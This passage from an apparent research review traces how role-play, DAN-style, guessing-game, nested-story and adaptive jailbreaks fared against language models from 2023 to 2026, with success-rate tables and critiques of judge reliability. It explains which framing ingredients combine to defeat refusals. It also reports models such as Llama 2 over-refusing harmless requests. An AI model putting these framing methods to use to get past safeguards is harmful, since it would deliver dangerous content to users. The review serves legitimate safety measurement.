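In Takemoto's other experiment, the November snapshot was vulnerable to new wording even without a character or a story. The experiment used an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrote each question in milder language up to 25 times. The attack succeeded on 81% of the questions in November and on more than 80% for the March and June snapshots. On questions about illegal activity, it succeeded on 60%, compared with 10% for the handwritten prompts and none for plain questions. Repeated rewriting can change a question's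 meaning, which may have inflated these figures somewhat. But between March and November, the old prompts' success rate fell by a third by Takemoto's measure, while the adaptive attack's rate barely fell.

Together these tests show that GPT-3.5's resistance in November 2023 depended heavily on how the prompt was written. They can't show whether OpenAI had trained the model to refuse text that looked like a jailbreak or had put a separate filter in front of the model.

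They also concern one snapshot of one model. Takemoto tested a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 and found a similar pattern. At least one handwritten prompt worked on 35.4% of questions, while asking the questions plainly worked on 46.9%. Takemoto's explanation is that most of the prompts were written for GPT-3.5. That could explain why a prompt had no effect, but it is harder to see why a poorly suited prompt would reduce the number of answers, unless it confused the model or triggered a refusal.

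Google's Gemini-Pro also gave fewer answers under attack on these questions. But on a second set of 50 more plainly harmful requests, the handwritten prompts succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini-Pro, compared with 8% against GPT-3.5 and 2% against GPT-4. As of the end of 2023, the old prompts had become less effective mainly against OpenAI's models.

### What happened on later models

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how suddenly the old prompts could fail. Every two weeks, the researchers attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with AIM, two other popular handwritten prompts and a range of automated methods. The handwritten prompts worked against GPT-3.5 until 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched the standard version of the model from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. After that, they largely stopped working. GPT-4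 stayed on its June 2023 snapshot throughout, and the success rates against it barely changed.

This suggests that the prompts lost effectiveness mostly when OpenAI released new versions, not through steady small fixes, at least for developers who used its models directly. It also means that a customer on the standard version of GPT-3.5 could still have used the old prompts in early February 2024, three months after OpenAI released a snapshot that resisted them.

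Chu and colleagues interpret the February change as better safety alignment, but their results on automated attacks make this doubtful as a full explanation. GPTFuzz, a program that makes random changes to handwritten jailbreaks, stayed about as effective after the switch. So did PAIR and TAP, two adaptive attacks that write their own prompts. Like the November snapshot, the January 2024 snapshot apparently resisted familiar jailbreak text much better than altered versions of it.

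Chu and colleagues tested AIM on the same June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 as Chen and colleagues, but found a success rate of 62%, twice the earlier study's 31%. The difference comes largely from the questions. Chu and colleagues included many that GPT-4 would answer without a jailbreak, so their baseline rate was 38%, against 5% in the earlier study. AIM raised the rate by similar amounts, 24 points in their study and 26 in the earlier one.

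AIM, a prompt from early 2023, still worked on some models in 2024 but not on others. In this comparison, it worked 99% of the time on Vicuna, an open-weight model with little safety training of its own, and 88% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. It worked 13% of the time on Meta's Llama 2 and never on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when Chu and colleagues asked them plainly, so AIM made it refuse many that it would otherwise have answered, as it appears to have done with GPT-3.5's November snapshot. Chu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models detect the unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as harmful content. Meta publishes the models' weights, and the team used attacks that need direct access to them, so the refusals probably came from the model's training and not from a separate filter. If so, a company can train a model to refuse particular wording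 without keeping a list of banned prompts.

However, Llama 3 resisted reworded prompts better than GPT-3.5 did. Chu and colleagues rewrote AIM with a template from the earlier MasterKey attack, and the new version succeeded only 7% of the time on Llama 3 and 5% on Llama 3.1. But AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks and repeatedly adjusts the text against the target model, succeeded 52% and 50% of the time on the same models, respectively.

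This result doesn't fit either of the simpler views well. Llama 3 had learned something that carried over to at least one new version of an old prompt, which is more than the blocked-wording view would predict. But part of what it learned seems to have been to reject jailbreaks as a kind of text, because a model responding only to the question would not have gone from 39% to zero.

A small test from late 2024 found that new DAN-style prompts could still succeed. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used such prompts to put seven questions about illegal activities to several chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 answered in full 43% of the time and ChatGPT-4 36% of the time, while Gemini and Perplexity refused everything. Microsoft's Copilot also rejected every prompt, but only because the prompts were too long. Seven questions are far too few for a precise rate, but they are enough to show that the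 alter-ego approach could still work after the original DAN text had stopped working.

By 2026, success rates were much lower on some models. Franco's fixed disguises, for example, almost never worked against two Anthropic models. Broad training may well be part of the reason, but GPT-3.5's November snapshot would also have looked fairly robust if tested only with the original wording.

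## How newly written stories and games fared from 2024 to 2026

New stories and games still worked as jailbreaks after DAN stopped working. In early 2024, a guessing game got harmful answers almost every time from GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model at the time, while an ordinary character prompt got none. Most of the high success rates since then come from older or open-weight models, or from tests on fake news, which safety datasets barely cover.

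### Guessing games, nested scenes and hidden requests in 2024

*Play Guessing Game with LLM* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new framings on the same questions. In its guessing game, the prompt gives clues inside a short piece of fiction, and the model has to infer the harmful request, which is never stated. The researchers compared this method with two common kinds of handwritten prompt, character role-play and text continuation. They also compared it with TAP, an adaptive attack that places the request in plausible scenarios, which Chu and colleagues had also used.

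The team used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and 100 from a second collection. Three of the researchers judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if all three agreed that the answer contained something negative, immoral or illegal. Each cell below gives the success rate on the AdvBench requests, then on the second collection.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
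|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% / 90% | 2% / 13% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 47% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Text continuation | 64% / 53% | 34% / 40% | 4% / 7% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| TAP | 42% / 37% | 34% / 26% | 24% / 13% | 24% / 14% | 4% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| Guessing game | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 92% / 83% | 4% / 3% | 32% / 29% |

Character role-play, the closest of these to DAN, worked nearly every time on GPT-3.5 but never on GPT-4 Turbo. The guessing game worked almost as often on GPT-4 Turbo as on GPT-3.5. A model that detected harmful content in any framing should have detected it in its own output, even if the user had never stated it explicitly.

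A simple list of blocked stories doesn't explain the results either, because GPT-4 Turbo accepted a fictional scene that Chang and colleagues had borrowed from an already well-known jailbreak. The model seems instead to have learned to refuse harmful requests that it could see. The TAP results support this. TAP writes new scenarios for each request, so OpenAI could not have blocked their wording in advance, yet its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was about half its rate on GPT-3.5 or less. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are better at spotting malicious intent inside a reasonable-looking scenario.

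The guessing game's near-perfect scores are somewhat inflated. The standard for a harmful answer was low, and only about 87% of GPT-4 Turbo's harmful answers matched the original request, which lowers its success rate to about 86% if only those are counted. Some of the harmful material was also already in the prompt, in the clues GPT-3.5 had supplied. But even a much stricter count would leave the game's success rate far above the 0% for character role-play.

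Llama 2 resisted almost everything because it was overcautious. Chang and colleagues found that it tended to refuse any prompt containing text from published jailbreaks, even with a harmless question inside. The 7B version (7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered only 20% of questions about how to prevent the crimes on the list. The 13B version answered 47% of them, but it was also easier to jailbreak.

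In November 2023, *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced nested scenes, which are stories within stories, with several characters at each level. Li, Zhou and colleagues later added tests on newer models, including GPT-4o. They used AdvBench with repeated requests removed, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

Their results are average harmfulness scores, which are easy to mistake for success rates. The scores appear to come from a five-point scale converted to percentages, so that a completely harmless answer gets 20%. If so, the average limits how many answers can have received the top score:

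largest possible share of top scores = (average − 20) / 80

GPT-4o averaged 46.4%, so at most 33% of its answers received the top score. The same calculation gives a maximum of 27% for GPT-4, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for Vicuna, an open-weight model.

The nested scenes were much less effective on a second set of questions, Jailbench. GPT-4o averaged 22.8%, so no more than about 4% of its answers can have received the top score. The Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all scored between 21% and 23%. Li and colleagues then made the attack adaptive by having another model ask follow-up questions based on each answer. GPT-4o's average rose to 57.4% and Llama 3 70B's to 34.6%, so the follow-up questions evidently mattered more than the story on this set.

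When Li and colleagues added a reminder to answer responsibly, GPT-4o's average on the first set fell from 46.4% to 20.8%. GPT-4o could apparently detect the harm in the nested story but often did not act on it without a reminder. The reminder did not help GPT-3.5, whose score rose slightly. A second defence, which shows the model examples of refusals, also worked on GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues report that it led models to decline ordinary requests for stories.

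The judge's scores may be unreliable. Li and colleagues ran the GPT-4 answers that the judge scored as most harmful through two automatic detectors, and both rated every answer safe. Either the detectors missed harm that a story had disguised, or the judge gave its highest scores to stories with little usable content.

In August 2024, Wang, Wang and colleagues described an attack in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* that hid a harmful request inside a harmless article on a related subject. This is a borderline case of fictional framing, although one of their examples presents the article as a film script. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard test, with a Llama 3 model as judge. The attack eventually worked on 76 of the requests against Vicuna, 77 against GPT-3.5, 50 against GPT-4 and 49 against Llama 2 7B.

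Those totals allow up to 50 attempts per request, with a different prompt each time, so they overstate what a single prompt could do. But GPT-4's total levelled off at around 45 after about 20 attempts, so roughly half of the requests failed with nearly every version. By comparison, the published JailbreakBench results for AIM, the Machiavellian character prompt from 2023, were 0% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

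In a smaller test with four requests, 56% of individual prompts worked on GPT-4 when the surrounding article was on a related subject and 30% when it was not. Extra text by itself may distract a model, but text that fits the request seems to work better.

### Stories written by a trained model in 2025

In 2024, anyone who wanted new fiction for a jailbreak had to write it or direct a general-purpose model to write it. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) trained a small model to write it automatically, using 529 harmful requests, each paired with a framing that had worked against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The trained model wrote one framing for each of 200 AdvBench requests that were not in its training data. The attack was static because the model got no feedback from the targets, but it used new wording for every request.

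The framings included film scripts, novel extracts and video game plans. Others were professional pretexts, such as a training exercise, which are not fiction in the ordinary sense.

| Approach, tested on GPT-OSS-20B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Request asked plainly | 1.5% |
| Framing by a model with no special training | 12.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks from earlier papers | 45.2% |
| Framing by the trained model | 81.0% |

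GPT-OSS-20B refused almost every harmful request when Ntais asked it plainly, so the framing accounts for nearly all of the 81%. The resilience gap is 98.5 − 19.0 = 79.5 percentage points, close to the largest possible. OpenAI had trained this model to refuse these requests, but the training did not carry over to new stories. The blocked-wording view predicts this, although the 45.2% for earlier jailbreaks suggests that many of the old prompts were not blocked either.

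When an untrained model was asked for a cover story, the prompts it wrote succeeded only 12% of the time, so GPT-OSS-20B could resist some fictional framings. It was vulnerable to those that resembled framings already known to work on it.

Ntais then sent the same 200 prompts to three other models.

| Target | Successes out of 200 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval | Success rate on hacking requests |
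|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 162 | 81.0% | 75.0–85.8% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 | 159 | 79.5% | 73.2–84.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4 | 133 | 66.5% | 59.7–72.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 33.0% | 26.9–39.8% | 25.0% |

The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be chance. Google and OpenAI released these two models in the same year, and the prompts were identical, so a recent release date does not guarantee resistance. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-OSS-20B, which is two years newer. This pattern fits the uneven-progress view.

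The cause of the difference is less clear. The attack had an advantage against GPT-OSS-20B because Ntais had selected training examples that worked on that model. But it did almost as well against Llama 3, which was not used in the selection, so this advantage probably explains only some of the gap. Ntais credits Google with more effective safety training. That may be right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a closed model accessed through Google's service, where a filter could have stopped some of the answers.

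Llama 3 sometimes wrote a harmful answer that a separate filter, Llama Guard 4, then replaced with a refusal. Ntais counted these answers as successes, arguing that an attacker could capture the text before the filter acted. Llama 3's 79.5% success rate therefore describes the model alone, and an ordinary user of the filtered system would have received fewer harmful answers. GPT-4's rate on hacking requests was lower largely because its code was too vague to use, and much less because it refused. A model with the same safety training but better coding ability might have had a higher rate.

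The type of harm also mattered, but its effect differed between models. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 93% of the hacking requests and 56% of those about physical harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 25% of the hacking requests and 41% of those about physical harm. Only 27 requests were about physical harm, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Ntais gives two slightly different accounts of the judging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers and people checked them. In the other, people judged first and used Claude for the roughly 15% of cases that were unclear. Either way, the standard was stricter than in the guessing-game study, because an answer had to contain information someone could act on.

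### One-sentence personas and fake news in 2026

A simple role-play still worked on leading models in tests published in 2026, but only for a harm they were already poor at refusing. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) contains about 300,000 instructions for producing fake news in 22 languages, with a tenth set aside for testing. Each instruction asks a model to rewrite a real news article with invented details that serve a financial, political, social or psychological motive. The role-play was one sentence telling the model that it was someone with a reason to mislead, such as a propagandist.

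GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 judged the answers, although they were also among the nine models tested. Any answer other than a refusal counted as a successful jailbreak, which is the loosest of the usual definitions.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction openly labelled as fake news | One-sentence persona added | Unrelated news articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 10.2% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
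| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8% | 12.5% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude 4 | 47.3% | 11.8% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 64.1% | 13.7% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8% | 20.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

GPT-5 complied with 76% of the instructions when they included a role-play persona and about half when they didn't, so the persona added 25 percentage points. Citing the 76% alone would be misleading, because it would credit role-play with compliance that occurred without it. The persona also did not make GPT-5's fake news articles more harmful, as their average harm score was 2.7 with the persona and 2.9 without it.

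The persona itself may not have caused the increase, because unrelated news articles with no character or story raised the success rate by about the same amount when placed before the instruction. Perhaps any extra text made the instruction look less like the ones these models had learned to refuse.

In the column for labelled instructions, the prompt stated outright that the task was to produce fake news. GPT-5's rate dropped from 51.2% to 10.2% with that label, even though the requested article was equally false in both cases. All nine models behaved this way, so they seem to have relied heavily on whether the prompt named the harm. GPT-4 Turbo had shown a similar weakness two years earlier, when it refused explicit requests but answered ones that were only hinted at.

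Kaneko and colleagues think developers have neglected fake news. They found that only 0.33% of the 417,787 entries in seven public safety datasets concerned fake news, compared with 4.20% for toxic content. Companies also use private data, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the models learned. The low share of fake news fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation.

The rates for the six open-weight models ranged from 84% to 91% with the persona. The rates for Qwen3-30B and Llama 3 70B are uncertain because the paper's separate results for them are about ten points higher than its overall averages imply.

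### Why elaborate framings outlast a bare persona

In most of these studies, the successful prompts did more than assign a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how much each part of a role-play prompt contributes. They divided the prompts into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested every combination of the three on 457 harmful requests from two standard collections.

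The results below are averages across three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) and four versions of the prompt. Model judges decided whether each answer gave concrete help towards something harmful.

| Parts of the role-play included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (request asked plainly) | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
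| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone added 3.8 percentage points to the baseline, the scenario 5.4 and the closing instructions 12.5. If these effects simply added up, the full prompt would succeed

13.9 + 3.8 + 5.4 + 12.5 = 35.6%

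of the time. It succeeded 80.2% of the time, so more than half of its effect came from the way the parts worked together. A plausible reason is that each part makes the others more believable. A job title means little without a situation in which someone would do that job, and a request for a detailed report looks odd until there is a reason to write one.

Blocking one ingredient may not be enough. The scenario and closing instructions reached 65.8% without a persona, so training a model to reject new identities would not address that combination.

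This finding doesn't fully explain why DAN prompts became less effective, because they always included more than a persona. The study also used respectable professionals as personas, such as a threat analyst or a military officer, and its scenarios were briefings and case studies rather than stories. An outlaw character or a fantasy plot might produce different results. Li and colleagues did find a similar effect with fiction. On Llama 2, changing the scene and nesting the story worked better together than either did alone.

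Chowdhury and colleagues also examined what happened inside the models. For each harmful request they wrote a harmless twin with the same subject and form, and compared the model's internal states for the two. Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests when asked plainly, and d the average difference when both are inside the role-play. Both are long lists of numbers. The researchers measured how much of the original difference survived:

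score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means the role-play left the original difference at full strength, and 0 means none of it remained.

On AdvBench requests where the role-play overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but 0.09 to 0.14 just before the model began its answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had weakened by the time they began to reply.

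When the researchers restored the missing difference in the internal states at that point, refusals returned, and in the best settings they returned for every request tested. The researchers had used the same requests to work out the change and to test it, so the result is stronger evidence that these states affect refusals than of how well a repair would work in general.

This complicates the choice between learned resistance and blocked wording. The models had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and could still do so during role-play, as learned resistance would suggest, but this ability did not reliably control their answers. Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives describes the result better, since the instructions to play the part seem to have outweighed the reason to refuse.

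When the researchers tried to fix the vulnerability by reversing the scenario's effect inside the models, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Claude v1.3 had shown the same problem in 2023.

These results all come from small models that anyone can download, and the detailed work on model internals was mostly on one of them. The role-plays also stated the harmful request openly. GPT-4 Turbo already refused most role-plays of that kind in 2024, so the 80.2% should not be taken as an estimate for a leading model.

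### Success on the leading models of the day

Only some of these results involve a model that was among the best available when the researchers tested it. The guessing game worked almost every time on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in February 2024, but hardly ever on the much smaller Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 Turbo's greater ability may have made it more vulnerable, since a model has to be good at inference to solve the puzzle. GPT-4o was also a leading model when Li and colleagues tested it, but their nested scenes had only moderate success on one set of questions and very little on the other.

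The 2025 figure of 81% is for a small open-weight model. The study's other high rates are for Llama 3, also open-weight, and GPT-4, which was old by then. Gemini 2.5 Flash was current, but it was the lighter, cheaper model in its family. Its 33% rate is still high for prompts that nobody had adapted to it, and it shows that new framings could get past a major company's current product in 2025.

The evidence on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in the second half of 2025, is about fake news. These models failed often, with or without a persona. Their failure rates may not apply to weapons or hacking, where developers have put far more effort into safeguards.

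The open-weight models of 2026 remain easy to jailbreak, as the MLCommons test also indicates. For the strongest closed models of 2026, the nearest comparison is Franco's one-shot persuasion attack, which worked at most 3% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. That attack mixes fiction with other tactics, so a carefully written story could have a higher or lower success rate.

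## Whether success rates from different years can be compared

Success rates published in different years are rarely comparable, because a change of judge can make the same set of answers look almost entirely harmful or almost entirely safe. Studies that keep the judge, questions and attacks the same still show a decline in jailbreak success, but most of that evidence concerns attacks that were already public.

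*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) quotes published success rates of 82.2% on GPT-4 for an attack called QueryAttack and 88.0% on the newer GPT-4o for an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense. The two tests used different attacks and different questions, so the rates don't show which model is safer, even though plotting them by date would make OpenAI's models appear to have become slightly less safe.

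### How far judges disagree about the same answers

Huang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the 660 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and discarded answers that contained a refusal phrase. They labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if it reflected an understanding of the request and was complete, clear and on topic. Three people independently labelled a sample of 100 and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

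The team then scored the same answers with judges from other studies and with its own judge, JailMeter. JailMeter splits an answer into pieces, keeps those relevant to the original question, and checks whether they fulfil the request. This should help with fiction, because it removes the story before scoring the rest.

Huang and colleagues report each judge's recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true successes that the judge flags. Precision is the share of the judge's flagged answers that are true successes. Their percentages fit a total of 73 true successes among the 330 answers, or 22%. The number of answers each judge flagged then follows:

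answers flagged = recall × true successes ÷ precision

For JailbreakRadar, a lenient judge, this gives 0.9863 × 73 ÷ 0.2361 ≈ 305. The last two columns below are similar calculations from the published percentages.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Answers flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 73 | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.63% | 23.61% | 305 | 92% |
| Judge from the past-tense study | 75.34% | 39.86% | 138 | 42% |
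| HarmBench | 80.82% | 52.68% | 112 | 34% |
| JailMeter, small version | 90.41% | 88.00% | 75 | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.71% | 69.23% | 26 | 8% |

(StrongREJECT's percentages fit about 314 scored answers, 70 of them true successes, so its 8% is a share of 314.)

If two teams had scored the same answers, one using JailbreakRadar in 2023 and the other using StrongREJECT in 2026, they could have reported a fall in the success rate from 92% to 8%. The distortion would usually be smaller in ordinary tests, which also include refusals that are easy to score. If the other 330 answers were all refusals and every judge scored them correctly, the reported rates would be 46% and 4%, and the true rate would be 11%.

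The lenient judge's apparent errors partly reflect its definition of success. It counts any answer related to the harmful question, while StrongREJECT requires the answer to be convincing and specific. The human labels follow a third definition, which Huang and colleagues chose themselves, so JailMeter had an advantage in this test.

Two of the studies behind the history of DAN used judging methods that did badly when Huang and colleagues tested them. One is the study by Chu and colleagues, later renamed JailbreakRadar, which tracked the AIM prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other is the study by Shen and colleagues, which tested the 2023 snapshots and whose method found none of the true successes. However, Huang and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-4o-mini, and either might do better with another model.

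A judge's results depend heavily on the model it runs on. By the same calculation, JailMeter flags 74 answers when it runs on GPT-4o-mini, 82 on GPT-4o, 62 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 5 on a small Qwen model. A newer model is not always better. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on GPT-5.1, it found none of the true successes. A team that switched its judge to GPT-5.1 might think that the models it was testing had become perfectly safe.

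Published success rates have changed after rescoring. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) cites an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo whose success rate fell from 93% to 69% under stricter judging.

### Why using the same judge is not enough

A judge can also make more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this distorts a comparison. Let *a* be the true success rate, *c* the share of true successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is

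reported rate = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the second.

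A study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A successor without that behaviour would have looked safer than Claude 2.1 even if it was equally easy to jailbreak.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform when the attack, the target model or the set of questions changes, and all three usually change from one year's study to the next. According to Pal, the judges in that audit did only slightly better than a coin flip under typical attack conditions. In Pal's own tests of 12 models, the judge agreed less with a human reviewer on the models that were easier to jailbreak, with a kappa of 0.91 for the model with the lowest success rate and 0.71 for the one with the highest. Older models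 tend to have higher success rates, so their figures may be the least reliable.

Success rates also depend on the number of tries per question, even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the 160 plain questions from Chu and colleagues' study 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually varied answers. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one try per question, although they used a somewhat different judge. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the jailbreak rates in Chu and colleagues' study were based on about 50 tries per question, while the baseline was based on only one. If that was also true of the AIM jailbreak, the extra tries may explain some of the 24-point rise that AIM seemed to cause on GPT-4.

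Some of those questions were also not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten questions about political activities. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be clearly allowed. A newer model that answered more of them might simply be following the policy better.

### What one judge found on 12 models

Huang and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using the same 60 questions, 11 methods and judge for four Llama and eight GPT models, which they arranged by release date. A change of judge therefore cannot explain the lower success rates they found on newer models. The judge was the small version of JailMeter. In the test on labelled answers, it flagged 75 successes when there were 73, so its errors nearly cancelled out.

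Only two of the 11 methods are plainly role-play, so the overall decline is weak evidence about role-play in particular. These two are a set of handwritten DAN-type prompts and DeepInception, which uses nested scenes. A third method, the adaptive attack PAIR, can use role-play and fictional scenarios among other tactics. The other eight work in different ways, such as turning the request into code, putting it in the past tense or spreading it over several messages.

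The way the researchers built the attacks may exaggerate the decline. When a method needed a model to develop its prompts, they used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini, then reused the prompts on the other models. Attacks developed on an older model probably work best on that model and its close relatives. This doesn't affect the DAN prompts, which people wrote by hand, but developers had years to train against those.

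The judge could also be less accurate on newer models. Huang and colleagues trained it on answers from Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o-mini, and the labelled jailbreak answers they tested it on all came from GPT-4o-mini. With 60 questions, the success rate for one method on one model has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between neighbouring releases could be due to chance.

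### Whether weaker models only look safer

Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resist complex jailbreaks only because they lose track of the instructions and give incoherent or irrelevant answers. Among leading models, this problem should make progress over time look smaller than it was. Newer models are usually better at following complicated instructions, so elaborate jailbreaks should have worked more often on them if their defences had stayed the same. A fall in the success rate is therefore stronger evidence of better defences than the raw figures suggest. When the newer model is small and the older one is large, a fall is weaker evidence, because the newer model may be worse at following the jailbreak's instructions.

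Pal found the opposite pattern with simpler attacks. Pal gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts, including ones from the DAN collection. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the small models were much easier to jailbreak than the large ones. The table shows the three Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Success rate, plain requests | Success rate, published jailbreaks | Increase in the odds of success | Unclear or incoherent replies to jailbreaks |
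|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 times | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 times | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 times | 1.4% |

Incoherence did not protect the smallest model. Even if the judge had wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success, the corrected rates would be 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, and the largest model would still be far safer than the other two. However, Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through online services, which may have had their own filters.

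The jailbreaks multiplied the largest model's odds of giving a harmful answer (the chance that it gives one divided by the chance that it doesn't) almost eightfold. Across all 12 models, they multiplied the odds by between 5.7 and 18.1. The largest model looks far more resistant in percentage points, because the jailbreaks added only 10.8 to its rate, compared with 59.0 to the smallest model's. Much of the large models' advantage may therefore come from refusing harmful requests more reliably in general, and less from recognizing the jailbreak. This is tentative, because the largest model's plain-request rate of 1.8% is about seven answers out of 400, and a few mistakes by the judge would change the result.

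### Whether the jailbroken answers are any good

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

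tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions on which the jailbreak got an answer, so failed jailbreaks do not count towards the tax.

PAIR, the method closest to role-play, had the highest tax (the share of accuracy lost), up to 92% on maths. The 70B model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, and a 91% tax would reduce that to about 8%. Some of the loss may have come from rewrites that changed the question, although the researchers tried to limit this by telling the attacking model to alter only the context. Other jailbreaks, such as filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, reduced accuracy only slightly.

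They also disguised maths problems as questions about crimes, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Huang and colleagues object that maths and biology questions may not represent real harmful requests, some of which, such as a request for a harmful essay, have no single correct answer.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this tax is much smaller on the strongest models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. A high success rate therefore overstates the danger of a jailbreak less on the strongest models.

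For jailbreaks based on role-play or inserted instructions, the loss was much smaller on Sonnet 4 than on Haiku 4.5, and it stayed below 10% on the stronger models. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Sonnet 4 but less capable, so the difference seems to come from capability rather than release date.

The two studies conflict on whether more capable models have a lower jailbreak tax, meaning they lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was no lower for larger Llama models, while Zhu and colleagues found that it was lower for more capable Claude models. Differences in the attacks may explain much of this conflict. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and excluded attacks that need another model to write them, such as PAIR. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and stronger models are better at reading codes. The researchers also tried ten ways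 of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker might.

Their results have other limits. They tested only one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on longer biology tasks that it carried out as an agent.

A falling success rate may overstate progress if the answers that jailbreaks still get are becoming more useful. As a hypothetical example, suppose jailbreaks get answers from an old model in 40% of attempts, and 20% of those answers are correct. With a new model, they get answers in 10% of attempts, and 90% are correct. An attacker would then get a correct answer in 8% of attempts on the old model and 9% on the new one. No study has measured both the success rate and the accuracy of the answers for the same role-play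 prompts over several years.

### Which findings survive

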